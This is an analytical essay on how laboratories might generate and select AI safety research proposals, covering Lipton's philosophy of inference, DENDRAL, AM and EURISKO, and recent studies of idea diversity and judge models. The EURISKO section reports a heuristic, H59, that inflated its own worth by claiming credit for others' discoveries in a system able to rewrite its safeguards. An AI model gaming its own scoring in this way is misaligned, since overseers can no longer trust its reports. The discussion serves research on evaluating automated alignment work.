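Scientists rank new theories with the help of theories they already accept. The accepted theories affect how scientists understand their instruments, how they describe the data and how plausible a new theory seems before the test. If most of the accepted theories were badly wrong, scientists would often rank a poor theory above a good one, so reliable ranking requires accepted theories that are at least roughly true. But these theories were themselves chosen in earlier rankings, and they could be roughly true only if earlier scientists often had roughly true theories among their candidates. So people who can rank theories reliably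 must belong to a community that has been fairly good at thinking of roughly true ones.

Lipton illustrates this with two isolated communities of scientists who have been equally good at ranking theories. One was lucky enough to generate true theories in the past, while the other generated only wild errors. The second community will be worse at judging the next theory, because it will judge it against a background full of mistakes.

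This is a good reply to the view that scientists might always be far from the truth. But Lipton adds that scientists do sometimes fail to generate even an approximately correct answer in a particular case, and a laboratory choosing from a single list of proposals could be one of those cases.

The reply also assumes that the same community produces the ideas and ranks them, but automated research doesn't require this. Lean can check a proof reliably without being able to propose one. A researcher's good judgement may show that her field has had good ideas, but not that the model's list contains any. Lipton's reassurance fits best when a model judges its own proposals, because the same background then guides both jobs. But his starting assumption that the ranking is reliable is then much harder to grant.

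Lipton also replies that scientists can compare a theory with its denial. One of the two must be true, so the list can't be a bad lot. For a laboratory, this means testing whether too few examples cause the sycophancy. If they don't, the laboratory has learned something true, but knowing that something else is the cause doesn't tell it how to fix the problem. Lipton anticipates the objection that the dull denial might nearly always win, and answers that in science the more interesting theory often does. But a theory can win only if somebody has thought of it.

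Lipton also points out that some decisions need more than a ranking. A doctor considering a drug with serious side effects needs to know how likely it is to work, not just that it is more likely to work than the other drugs. A scientist deciding whether to develop the best available theory or look for a better one faces the same difficulty. Lipton therefore suggests that the rule might mean inferring the best explanation only if it is good enough. Dellsén notes in *Explanatory Consolidation* that many philosophers have assumed this solves the problem, but he doubts that they have explained it adequately. Laboratories can use a rough version by deciding before the test how large an improvement would justify adopting a fix, and by looking for more proposals if none reaches that threshold.

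### DENDRAL and the complete list

A reliable ranking would be enough if scientists could generate every possible competitor and knew they had done so. Lipton calls this "exhaustion" and thinks it hopeless for science in general, but it was practical in one small area of chemistry.

DENDRAL, a program that researchers at Stanford University began in the 1960s, helped chemists work out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. A chemical formula gives the number of atoms of each kind, but the same atoms can often join into different molecules, called structural isomers. For example, two carbon atoms, six hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom can form ethanol, which boils at 78 °C, or dimethyl ether, which boils at −24 °C. These are the only possibilities, because carbon makes four bonds, oxygen two and hydrogen one. If a pure sample with this formula is liquid at room temperature,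 it must therefore be ethanol, since ruling out dimethyl ether leaves no other candidate.

Larger formulae allow far more structures than a person can reliably write down. DENDRAL's generator could list every structure that met the chemists' constraints, and the program could then compare these candidates with the measurements. Chemists had claimed in leading journals to have found all the isomers of various formulae. According to Lenat's *EURISKO*, DENDRAL's systematic search often found structures missing from those published lists. These were modest examples of unconceived alternatives, and the program could find them because it didn't depend on what occurred to a chemist.

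Such a list is complete only relative to its constraints. If the chemist enters the wrong formula, the generator will list every structure that fits that formula, and the correct structure will not be among them. Parts of safety research allow the same approach. A laboratory could take five strengths of a penalty for changing answers, four amounts of training data and three ways of detecting new evidence, and test all 60 combinations. That would cover this one idea thoroughly, but safety research has no equivalent of the rules of chemical bonding that could be used to list every other kind of fix.

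### Searching by heuristics

When nobody can list all the candidates, a program has to search selectively. AM, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat completed in 1976, explored elementary mathematics this way. It started with simple concepts and used many heuristics to suggest new concepts and conjectures and to judge how interesting they were. In *The Nature of Heuristics*, Lenat calls heuristics "compiled hindsight", which is close to Stein and Lipton's view that guided guesses depend on earlier successes.

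AM stored each concept as a short program in the programming language LISP. The program for "set of sets", for example, checked that something was a set whose members were all sets. If AM replaced "set" with "list" in this code, it had a test for lists of lists. It could then treat this test as the definition of a new concept and look for examples and patterns. AM reached arithmetic through such steps. Lenat attaches little significance to that, because AM had started with bags, collections that can hold the same item more than once, and bags are a natural way to represent the inputs of arithmetic.

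Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used the program AM to illustrate their wider complaint that much research on artificial intelligence relied on large, impressive programs whose theoretical content was unclear. They found AM's techniques "somewhat obscure" despite its performance. This matters for coverage as well as for good scientific practice, because outsiders who don't know how a program arrives at its ideas can't tell which ideas it would have missed.

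In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, printed directly after the criticism in the same journal, Lenat and Brown attribute AM's power to its heuristics and its eventual failure to its inability to discover new ones for the fields it opened up. They also give a crucial role to representation, the form in which a program stores its concepts. Lenat's paper on EURISKO explains that small changes to short LISP programs often produce sensible mathematics, because LISP and mathematics are closely related. AM was in effect exploring short LISP programs, and the language happened to give it many good candidates. Lenat understood this clearly only while working on EURISKO, AM's successor.

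That successor, EURISKO, was supposed to discover new heuristics too. When Lenat applied the kind of changes AM made to heuristics written in LISP, the results were almost always useless. He then designed a language that divided each heuristic among dozens of labelled slots, and small changes usually made sense again. He attributes the improvement to a change in what the program could easily propose. He admits that this explanation is somewhat circular, since he drew it from the programs it is supposed to explain. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, remarks that no generation of automated super-mathematicians followed AM.

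Lenat describes a related limit on programs that test their ideas in a simulator. With a simulator of Newtonian physics, a program might rediscover Newton's laws but could never arrive at Einstein's. Even if it proposed Einstein's laws, they would fail the simulator's tests wherever they differed from Newton's.

EURISKO also had a fault in selection that better ideas would not have fixed. The program gave each heuristic a numerical worth, based partly on the discoveries it had contributed to. H59, one of the first heuristics that EURISKO created, quickly reached 999, nearly the highest value possible. Lenat and his colleagues couldn't at first see why. Whenever another part of the program made a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. The heuristics could alter all of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard against this, so Lenat eventually put a small part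 of the code where they couldn't change it. Another heuristic was that all heuristics created by the machine were terrible and should be deleted. That problem ended when EURISKO happened to delete this heuristic early on.

### The arithmetic of coverage

A language model can in principle write any proposal that somebody could put into words, but it may be so unlikely to write some of them that a laboratory will never see them.

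Let *p* be the share of a model's proposals that belong to a certain kind, such as those that change how raters mark answers. The chance that one proposal is of some other kind is 1 − *p*. If the laboratory draws *n* proposals independently, the chance that all of them are of other kinds is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of getting at least one of the kind it needs is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Share of output, *p* | Chance with 100 proposals | Chance with 1,000 proposals | Proposals needed for a 95% chance |
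|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | Nearly 100% | 59 |
| 0.5% | 39% | 99% | About 600 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | About 30,000 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | No number is enough |

The last column comes from solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 for *n*. For small *p*, *n* is about 3/*p*, because ln 0.05 is close to −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*.

When Lenat used EURISKO to search for new devices on computer chips, about one plausible candidate in 500 was interesting, so about 1,500 candidates would give a 95 per cent chance of at least one interesting device. He thought that a rate of one in a billion would have made the task unsuitable for the computers of the 1980s, and that at one in five nobody would need the program. EURISKO could work out a device's behaviour by computer, but a laboratory that has to train an assistant to test each proposal can test far fewer.

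The formula assumes that the proposals are independent and that *p* stays the same, so it may overstate a model's chance of finding the idea. Suppose that half of all reasonable prompts never lead to the needed idea and the other half lead to it 1 per cent of the time. The average is still 0.5 per cent. But if the laboratory picks one of these prompts at random and uses it for all hundred proposals, its chance falls from 39 to about 32 per cent, and can never rise above 50 per cent however many proposals it asks for. Varying the prompts removes this limit. A prompt that mentions the raters would help much more, but to write it, someone would already need to have part of the idea.

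A better selector can't raise the chance that the AI generates a proposal of the needed kind. If each of *n* proposals is of that kind with probability *p*, and the selector recognises such a proposal with probability *s* each time it sees one, the chance that at least one reaches the experiment is 1 − (1 − *ps*)ⁿ. For a hundred proposals and *p* = 0.5 per cent, that chance is 22 per cent with a selector that recognises half of the good proposals and 39 per cent with a perfect one. If *p* is 0.01 per cent, it is 1 per cent even with a perfect selector.

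Now suppose that the laboratory also asks for ten proposals from a source in which 5 per cent are of the needed kind. There is a 40 per cent chance that at least one of those ten is of that kind. The original selector misses half of what it should recognise, which lowers the chance of finding one to about 22 per cent. So when only 0.01 per cent of the model's own proposals are of the needed kind, adding ten from elsewhere helps far more than perfecting the selector.

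### A second source of ideas

An independent selector cannot broaden a narrow pool of proposals. It can sometimes reveal that the pool is too narrow, if every proposal fails a test that a good one would pass. The failed runs may also give someone a new idea, but the laboratory still needs a person or program able to produce it.

The second source needs to be strong where the proposer is weak. Another model may have the same weaknesses if its developers trained it on similar text and towards similar answers. Researchers have measured how narrow models' ideas can be. People who work on the same problem and read the same papers may also share blind spots. A source can be worse than the proposer on average and still be useful, because the laboratory only wants the proposals that the proposer would hardly ever write. The selector must also let those proposals through, which it won't do if it prefers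 work that resembles the proposer's.

For attacks, a second source can also help a laboratory estimate how many weaknesses it has missed, if the two sources don't tend to find the same ones. In the sycophancy project, the laboratory could start with complaints from users. A user who learned from an editor that the assistant had overpraised her poem would give the laboratory an attack unlike any of the thousand its model generated.

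## How are models' research proposals biased?

A model asked for many research ideas soon mostly repeats itself. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, write 4,000 short ideas on each of seven topics in language model research, including safety. Although the prompt listed the titles of earlier ideas and told the model to avoid repeating them, only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas on each topic were distinct.

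To count the repeats, they turned each idea into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. The similarity of two ideas is the cosine of the angle between their lists, *a* and *b*:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The similarity is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts have little in common. The researchers counted an idea as a duplicate if its similarity to any earlier idea was above 0.8, a threshold they chose after reading sample pairs. Later ideas have more predecessors to resemble, so the rate of new ones would fall somewhat even for an inventive proposer, but here it fell so far that the total number of distinct ideas levelled off. In the coverage formula, *p* was fairly large for a couple of hundred ideas and tiny for the rest.

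Seventy-nine researchers, who did not know which ideas came from the model, still rated its best ideas as more novel than ideas by 49 human experts. The model can score well on novelty despite repeating itself, because a reviewer who reads only a handful of ideas never sees the thousands of near-copies. The experts may also have had better ideas than the ones they submitted. Most thought of theirs on the spot, and on average they placed them in about the top 43 per cent of their own past ideas. The experts were not asked for 4,000 ideas each, so the study can't show how soon people would start repeating themselves.

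### Would other models have different ideas?

Asking several models may widen a laboratory's pool of proposals only a little. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) tested more than 70 language models on open-ended questions of the kind ordinary users ask, and found average similarities of 71 to 82 per cent between different models' answers. When 25 of the models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, the answers formed just two main clusters.

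*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that such a figure means little without a baseline for how similar two different ideas look. "Time is a river" and "time is a thief" are different metaphors, but both are short sentences about time, so their embeddings may be close together. The paper's authors collected 750 metaphors from 15 models, had another model label what each one compared time to, and used pairs with different comparisons as the baseline. Pairs in the original study passed the 0.8 threshold two to three times as often as the baseline pairs. The objection therefore doesn't account for all of the similarity, but the original study had no human answers for comparison.

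*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured how varied models' scientific hypotheses are. Twelve models from four companies were each given the full text of 102 papers in materials science and biology, and asked for ten new hypotheses extending each paper. The Vendi score estimates how many distinct hypotheses a set effectively contains. For a set of ten, it is 1 if all are the same and 10 if they have nothing in common. For the materials papers, ten hypotheses from one model scored 2.9, and ten from ten different models scored 3.6. For the biology papers, the scores were 2.6 and 3.1.

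All these hypotheses had to extend the same paper, which would make them similar whoever wrote them. Comparing them with ten hypotheses from ten researchers would show how much of the similarity comes from the task. But the task was the same for one model as for ten, and adding nine models still yielded less than one extra distinct hypothesis. Bisht and colleagues suspect that post-training makes the hypotheses similar by moving models towards answers that human annotators find familiar. Their experiment is consistent with this but doesn't test it, since they did not compare models before and after post-training.

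Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) report somewhat more hopeful results in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*. They compared hypotheses from 26 models. The models without a reasoning stage clustered tightly, while reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, covered a wider range and differed more from one another. Models from the same company were no more alike than models from different companies, so a laboratory can't assume that adding another company's model will give it a different source of ideas.

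Asking models for creativity also has limited effect. In *IDEAFix* (2026), a study of how models respond to design briefs, some prompts made individual ideas rarer and more novel, but the models' solutions remained similar to one another and strongly skewed toward digital technology.

### Nine agents and eleven families of ideas

In safety research, the clearest evidence of narrowing comes from two studies of agents that propose, run and analyse alignment experiments, which Anthropic calls automated alignment researchers (AARs). *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes teams of nine Claude agents working in parallel on how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's answers. The agents in one team chose their own approaches, while each agent in the other team received a different, rather vague research direction and worked out the concrete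 ideas itself.

Claude sorted every idea into one of eleven families. They included self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers, distillation, in which it learns from another model's output, and data filtering, which removes doubtful training examples. The last family was "other". To track how widely a team was searching, the researchers calculated the Shannon entropy of its ideas at each step:

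*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of agents working in family *i*, and *H* is in bits. Raising 2 to the power *H* gives the number of equally popular families that would produce the same variety. The examples below are invented.

| What nine agents are working on | Entropy | Equivalent number of equally popular families |
|---|---|---|
| All nine on self-training | 0 bits | 1 |
| Seven on self-training, two on distillation | 0.76 bits | 1.7 |
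| Three on each of three families | 1.58 bits | 3 |
| Each on a different family | 3.17 bits | 9 |

The team without assigned directions soon converged on a few families of methods, such as self-training. The team with assigned directions kept exploring a wider range, improved faster and finished with a higher score. This result is striking because assigning directions takes little effort, but the comparison included only one team of each kind. The researchers also estimated the uncertainty by resampling individual agents, which were not independent because agents in a team read each other's findings.

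The agents may have narrowed their search by copying one another's successes, but this is probably not the whole explanation. Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas before any experiments began, and it also leaned heavily towards self-training. Further rounds of sampling, checking and debate reduced the skew but did not remove it. Agents that worked from the pool did much worse than agents with vague directions, partly because they had committed to ideas many of which sounded principled but failed in practice. These observations come from development runs that the researchers did not repeat at full scale.

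### One method for each problem

The second study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), covered ten kinds of misbehaviour instead of one research problem. It examined 1,601 training methods that Claude agents had proposed. Each kind of misbehaviour had one dominant method, though not always the same one. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following a 2023 paper by J. Wei and colleagues. For power-seeking, 95 per cent used preference optimisation, which takes pairs of answers and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse. The researchers conclude that the agents followed the dominant literature on each problem.

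This resembles the imaginary sycophancy project, in which every proposal added training examples. But the percentages partly reflect the conditions of the experiment. Every agent in a team could read the same survey of earlier research. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one processor, which is why reinforcement learning was rare. A proposal to change how human raters mark answers would not have qualified, because a method had to be a program that trained the model.

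The categories were also broad. In the main sycophancy run, 74 per cent of the methods steered the model's internal activity, usually to produce a less sycophantic version for the model to learn from. Sorting the proposals by that feature would have revealed more variety than sorting them only by main training method. The agents could also change course. On jailbreaks (attacks that get a model to comply with harmful requests), they began by having the model imitate good answers and switched to preference optimisation once it worked better.

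### Does narrowing make the results worse?

A pool of proposals can be narrow because the proposer has found what works. Chen and colleagues restricted the sycophancy agents in several further runs to see which parts of a method mattered. When the agents could only train the model to imitate example answers, their best method closed 6.0 per cent of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one. Allowing self-distillation, in which the model learns from another version of itself, raised this to 18.7 per cent, and an unrestricted run reached 26.4 per cent. These were single runs, but they suggest that the agents had good reason to prefer self-distillation.

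Across the ten kinds of misbehaviour, the breadth of ideas did not correlate with performance. The entropy of the ideas declined slightly, staying at roughly half its maximum, while the scores kept rising. Teams reached about 80 per cent of their final score in the first quarter of a run, when they were exploring a little more than they did later. This is weak evidence that exploration helped, because the best score so far usually rises fastest at the beginning anyway.

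The April result shows that a team can stay varied, but the August study suggests that assigning different starting points may not be enough. In an experiment on jailbreaks, teams whose five agents began with five different human ideas had an entropy of 1.9 bits, against 1.5 for teams that shared one, but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half of the run, all the teams were near 0.4 bits, equivalent to about 1.3 equally popular families out of a possible eight, and starting with different ideas had not improved scores. One possible reason is that the instructions let an agent drop its original idea if another clearly did better.

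Entropy and benchmark scores cannot show what the agents would have found by exploring other ideas, so Chen and colleagues reran the search on two problems with a novelty filter. A judge model with web access rated how surprising each proposal would be to a researcher who knew the literature, on a scale from 1 to 100, and the agents could test only proposals that scored above 60. Rejected proposals used few resources, so the agents could keep trying. The researchers then tested the winning methods with Petri, an automated audit in which one model holds conversations meant to provoke misbehaviour and a judge model scores the worst misbehaviour.

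| | Novelty of the best method without the filter | Novelty with the filter | Novelty of human ideas | Benchmark score with the filter | Petri audit with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 39 | 64 | 36 | Better | Worse |
| Power-seeking | 42 | 66 | 41 | About the same | Much safer |

Claude models made both the filter's ratings and the final ones, so the rise in novelty is unsurprising. The audits are more informative. On sycophancy, the novel method did better on the benchmarks but was only slightly safer than the untrained model in the audit. Its gains didn't carry over to open conversation, so novelty alone is a poor reason to choose a method.

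On power-seeking, the ordinary search missed a method that was much safer in the audit than the one it found. The benchmarks that guided the search couldn't have revealed this, because both methods scored about the same on them. This is only one case, but it shows that a narrow search can match a wide one on the measure it optimises and still miss a better fix, so the lack of correlation between breadth and scores is less reassuring than it first appears.

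The human ideas in the table are no more novel than the agents' usual winners. Chen and colleagues found a similar overlap on deception, where the best human idea and the agents' best method both worked by training the model to give the same answer under pressure as without it. The human researchers had to follow the same rules as the agents and spent at most eight hours on each idea, so they might have been more original in other circumstances. Still, a laboratory that compares its model with experienced researchers could easily find that both favour the same ideas.

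### Missing null hypotheses

A null hypothesis claims that there is no effect, difference or relationship. For example, a researcher might propose that penalising an assistant for changing its answer has no effect on sycophancy once the assistant has been trained on enough examples. If an experiment supported this, the laboratory could drop the penalty. Without such proposals, the laboratory will collect many ideas for new safety measures but few for finding out which existing ones are useless.

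Bao and colleagues measured how often models make such proposals. They took 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and used a model to extract each paper's research puzzle, background and hypotheses. They then gave the puzzle and background to the 26 models and asked for hypotheses, discarding cases where the text revealed the paper's hypotheses.

One of their examples concerns small loans to groups whose members are all responsible if one fails to pay. Borrowers repay these loans more often than individual ones, and the human hypothesis is that this happens because group members watch and pressure each other. A null hypothesis would be that shared responsibility has no effect and the groups differ in some other way.

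People rarely proposed null hypotheses, and all 26 models did so even less often. These included the reasoning models, which had a wider range of ideas, and two research agents that could search the web.

The researchers counted null hypotheses with a program that looks for wording such as "no effect". It was 99.5 per cent accurate in tests, but a model had written the test examples, so the program might miss null hypotheses that are worded unusually. Part of the gap may exist because the human hypotheses came from finished papers. An author who already knows that two things are unrelated can easily present this as the hypothesis, whereas the models saw only the puzzle. All the models predate 2026, so the size of the gap may have changed.

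Bao and colleagues think the published record is the likely cause. Scientists are more likely to publish positive findings than null ones, and they leave many failed experiments unpublished, so models see few null claims in training. The study didn't test this explanation, but it fits the August finding that agents follow the dominant literature. Bisht and colleagues cite a case that shows the value of the missing material. In 2016, chemists trained a machine-learning model on records that included unpublished failed attempts to make certain crystals. The model then chose better conditions for making new crystals than experienced chemists did.

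### Biases that nobody has counted

The reasoning models produced a wide variety of hypotheses but hardly ever proposed that something had no effect. Researchers found this gap because they looked for null hypotheses. Similarity scores alone would not have revealed it, and a laboratory that relied on them could have concluded that the models' ideas were fine.

The families in the AAR studies have the same limitation. In August, a Claude agent drew up the list of families for each problem from a literature review, and the agents that proposed the methods also read the literature. If published work neglects some kind of fix, the proposals may leave it out and the list may have no category for it. Entropy would not reveal this, because a family with no proposals adds nothing to the total, whether or not it is on the list. A proposal for a new kind of fix might be classified as "other" or placed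 in the nearest familiar family.

Careful study design can also hide a bias. Si and colleagues worried that models might prefer safer topics than people do, which could make the models' ideas seem less exciting to reviewers, so they matched the topics of the human and model ideas. This was right for a fair comparison of novelty, but the study then couldn't show which topics a model would choose for itself, and a laboratory that lets a model set its research agenda would want to know this.

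The established biases are a tendency to repeat ideas, a preference for well-published methods and a shortage of null hypotheses, though the size of each is somewhat uncertain. There may be other biases, but none of these studies counted the categories needed to detect them. Models might, for instance, prefer fixes that are easy to score, or problems that a laboratory can study without delaying a release. Once someone has suggested such a bias, the laboratory can test for it fairly easily by sorting its stored proposals again.

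Thinking of the category is harder. Comparing the models' proposals with people's may suggest one, especially if readers describe the differences before anyone sorts the proposals into categories.

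## Can models pick the good proposals?

A laboratory with two hundred proposals and the money to test ten has to make most of its choices without running experiments. A model can rank them all in minutes, but checking whether the ranking is any good is harder. Researchers have mostly compared models' choices with expert opinions and, less often, with experimental results.

### Predicting what safety researchers prefer

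*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) introduces the first benchmark for judging AI safety proposals. In each item, a model sees two proposals and must pick the one an experienced safety researcher preferred.

Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote all the proposals. Baig and colleagues started from 93 proposals that staff of Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute had written for a four-month research fellowship. Opus 4.6 read these and wrote questions that might have led to them. One question was what research would help when a system resists every attack in testing but fails against unfamiliar ones after release. For each question, the model then wrote 80 new proposals in batches of four.

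Human raters never saw most of these proposals. Opus 4.6 graded them and kept the best of each batch, which left 20 per question. A model then scored those 20 by how closely they resembled the human proposals. An agent running Opus 4.6 used the scores to pick three per question, while also aiming for variety and taking some human advice. Finally, the model rewrote each of the three ten times, and a judge model chose the best version. This produced 135 proposals on 45 questions.

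Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety rated the proposals. For each question, four of them read the proposals, gave each an overall score from 1 (typical language model output) to 5 (the standard of a full-time safety researcher), and said how confident they were. The four then split into two pairs, and each pair discussed its disagreements and revised its scores. The pairs did not confer with each other, so Baig and colleagues could check one pair's scores against the other's.

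The benchmark contains 92 comparisons among 50 of the proposals. In each one, a researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after the discussion and scored them at least two points apart. Scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with that person were higher for the same proposal 77 per cent of the time. Baig and colleagues treat this figure as the accuracy of a human expert.

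The 19 models tested scored between 41 and 60 per cent, where guessing would give 50, and Anthropic's Fable 5 scored highest. With 92 comparisons, a model that guesses will usually score between 40 and 60 per cent, so even the best score is only just distinguishable from chance. If all 19 models were guessing independently, there would be about a 38 per cent chance (1 − 0.975¹⁹) that at least one would beat the upper end of that range. Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing. As it spent more effort on reasoning, its score rose from 48 to 60 per cent, and from 46 to 58 per cent in a version of the test where it scored one proposal at a time.

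The filtering probably makes this test harder than a laboratory's real task. Opus 4.6 had already removed the proposals it graded badly, so the remaining ones were those it had rated fairly good. Its score of 45 per cent therefore doesn't show whether it could spot a poor proposal among the original 80, and other models with similar standards would be at the same disadvantage. The result is more relevant to a laboratory that has already used a model to thin out its proposals, and it suggests that a similar model can't then choose the winners.

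### Where the models' choices go wrong

Some models' answers depended heavily on which proposal came first. Swapping the two changed the probability that the most sensitive model gave to each by about 25 percentage points on average, compared with about 4 points for Fable 5. Part of this is ordinary inconsistency, since the models also gave different answers when they saw the same pair twice in the same order. Baig and colleagues averaged over both orders, which removes a simple preference for the first position, but the models most sensitive to order still tended to score lower.

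The models also chose less accurately when they could see the question above the proposals. The researchers were told to ignore how well a proposal answered its question, because all of them answered it well enough. The models received the same instructions but often chose the proposal that answered the question more closely. When both proposals addressed the same question, Fable 5 agreed with the researcher in only 31 per cent of cases, compared with 47 per cent when the question was hidden. Across five leading models, hiding the question raised accuracy on such pairs by 17 percentage points.

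There were only 18 of these pairs, so the figures are rough. But these pairs are the part of TASTE most like the sycophancy project, where all two hundred proposals answer the same request. A model with this habit might prefer "train the assistant to resist pushback" to "find out what the raters have been rewarding", because the first sounds more like what the laboratory asked for. Hiding the request isn't a complete remedy, because when the two proposals came from different questions, Fable 5 fell from 69 to 61 per cent when it couldn't see the questions.

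Baig and colleagues also asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important and which was newer. The models' overall preferences closely followed their judgments of importance, which had little relation to the researchers' choices. Their judgments of novelty matched the researchers' choices better (correlations of 0.36 to 0.51) but had almost no connection with their own overall preferences. Asking a model which proposal is newer may therefore be more useful than asking which it prefers overall. The data set is small, so a laboratory would want to test this on fresh proposals first. In Anthropic's August study, the most novel method for sycophancy did well on benchmarks but poorly in an audit.

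Showing the models examples of earlier ratings had mixed effects. Moonshot's Kimi K3 improved from 59 to 66 per cent, while Anthropic's Opus 5 fell from 51 to 41. The written justifications suggest that examples may not help much because the models often picked up simple rules about a particular researcher, such as a dislike of synthetic data, and applied them to proposals where they didn't fit.

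### How far do researchers agree with one another?

The researchers' first, individual preferences agreed only 53 per cent of the time. The final figure, for strongly confident judgements after discussion, was 68 per cent, but the discussion seems to explain only part of the difference. When Baig and colleagues included judgements at every level of confidence, agreement was no better after the discussion than before, at 49 per cent. Among strongly confident judgements, it rose from 59 to 68 per cent. Averaging the two partners' earlier scores gave 57 per cent, so talking seems to have added something, though these percentages rest on roughly 60 comparisons each. The rule that the scores must differ by two points then raised agreement further.

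The 77 per cent therefore applies only to pairs on which somebody had a strong and settled opinion, so we can't expect two safety researchers to agree that often on ordinary proposals. If a laboratory replaced its judge model with one researcher, a second researcher would often disagree with the first one's choices on the unfiltered pairs. The proposals had already passed the model's filters, so many were probably close in quality, which would make disagreement more common.

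A model sorted 129 disagreements from the recorded discussions by their main cause. In 17 per cent, one researcher had misread the proposal, which a conversation can correct. Another 23 per cent came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, and only an experiment is likely to settle those. In 21 per cent, the researchers gave different weight to importance, novelty and ease of execution, so they could have agreed on every fact and still chosen differently.

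The panel was also small, and three researchers supplied 79 of the 92 labels. One of them supplied 38, so a model that shared that researcher's taste would score much higher as a result. Each researcher had 90 minutes before the discussion to read and rate the proposals for five questions, or about six minutes per proposal. A commenter on the web forum LessWrong doubted that the test in *TASTE* allowed enough resources for a considered opinion.

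The gap between models and people is also uncertain. Four of the proposals appear in ten comparisons each. Without those proposals, 52 comparisons remain, estimated human accuracy falls to about 70 per cent, and Fable 5 scores 62 per cent. In the main test, the models had to predict a particular researcher's opinion. When Baig and colleagues asked for the models' own opinions instead, Opus 5's score rose from 51 to 62 per cent. It would be unwise to choose a judge model by its place in this ranking.

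Using similarity to human proposals as a sign of quality works against the unusual proposals that a laboratory might most want a selector to recognise. Baig and colleagues judged that filtering by similarity improved the proposals, but acknowledge that it made them less novel. If a model had proposed changing how raters mark answers, and none of the 93 human proposals resembled that idea, the filter would probably have removed it. TASTE can't show whether models or researchers would have recognised its value.

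*IdeaTaste* (2026) provides some support for the filter. It gave six models research published up to 2025 and compared their more than 90,000 proposals with papers that appeared in 2026. Experts who rated a selection without knowing the source gave the lowest ratings to proposals that resembled no human paper. Unusual proposals are therefore probably weaker on average, but some may still be good, and reviewers may find it harder to see the promise of an unfamiliar idea.

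Baig and colleagues tried a more direct test, with a different method of generating proposals. One of the three researchers read 40 model-written proposals and shortlisted three, and the other two researchers chose the best two of those. In December 2025 they entered both in the real selection round for the fellowship without telling the selectors that a model had written them, and none of the selectors noticed. One proposal finished 37th out of 74 and the other came last. Two entries are too few to establish how good models' proposals are, but the researchers and the selectors disagreed sharply about the one that came last.

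### Can a model spot an unsound experiment?

Some faults in a proposal are objective. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a penalty for changing answers reduces sycophancy, but plans to measure only how quickly the assistant replies. That experiment can't test the idea, however important the idea is. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models detect such faults before anyone runs the experiment.

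They took papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and used a model to reduce each to its hypothesis and experimental plan, without the results. They labelled each proposal sound or unsound based on the soundness scores the conference's reviewers had given the paper, excluding papers with middling scores or disagreement among reviewers. This left 641 sound proposals and 458 unsound ones.

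Twelve models then judged them. With a standard instruction, they approved on average 91.8 per cent of the sound proposals (recall), but also 74.0 per cent of the unsound ones (the false-positive rate). When Ho and colleagues told the models to reject any proposal that was not clearly strong, the false-positive rate fell to 19.9 per cent, but recall fell to 36.2 per cent.

The conference reviewers had seen the results, so they may have called a plan unsound because it turned out badly. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 machine learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the plans alone. Under the standard instruction, the models still approved 64.8 per cent of the proposals these researchers judged unsound. However, only one researcher judged each proposal, and the TASTE discussions show how much opinions can differ.

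What these rates mean for a shortlist depends on how many proposals are sound to begin with. If *b* is that share, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of approved proposals that are sound is

*br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Suppose 20 of 100 proposals are sound. The strict judge would pass about 7 of the sound ones (0.362 × 20) and about 16 of the flawed ones (0.199 × 80). The table applies the same calculation to other judges from the study.

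| Judge | Sound proposals passed (of 20) | Flawed proposals passed (of 80) | Share of those passed that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, everything passes | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Average model, standard instruction | 18 | 59 | 24% |
| Average model, strict instruction | 7 | 16 | 31% |
| GPT-5.4, standard instruction | 15 | 28 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, strict instruction | 13 | 22 | 37% |

If the laboratory picks ten proposals at random from those that the average strict judge passed, about three will be sound, compared with two if it picks from the whole pile. This is a real improvement at almost no cost. A laboratory that can run only ten experiments may not mind losing 13 sound proposals if the sound ones are interchangeable. But if only one of them would change how raters mark answers, the strict judge will probably reject that one, since it rejects about 64 per cent of sound proposals.

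Instructions are a crude way to adjust a judge. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, was one of the better judges under the standard instruction but approved none of the sound proposals under the strict one. Claude Opus 4.6 became more balanced under the strict instruction. A laboratory therefore needs a set of proposals with known verdicts to check how a new instruction affects its judge.

Models are better at catching gross errors. Ho and colleagues altered 100 sound proposals so that the experiments no longer matched the hypotheses, and GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77 to 1 per cent. Using a model to remove proposals this bad seems sensible, even if the laboratory then leaves the finer choices to someone else. However, all the original proposals came from papers written by people, so faults in model-written proposals may be easier or harder to catch.

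### Do models prefer their own writing?

In TASTE, one model wrote the proposals and also did much of the early selection. A laboratory may do the same for convenience, but this risks self-preference, a judge model's tendency to rate its own output above equally good output from elsewhere.
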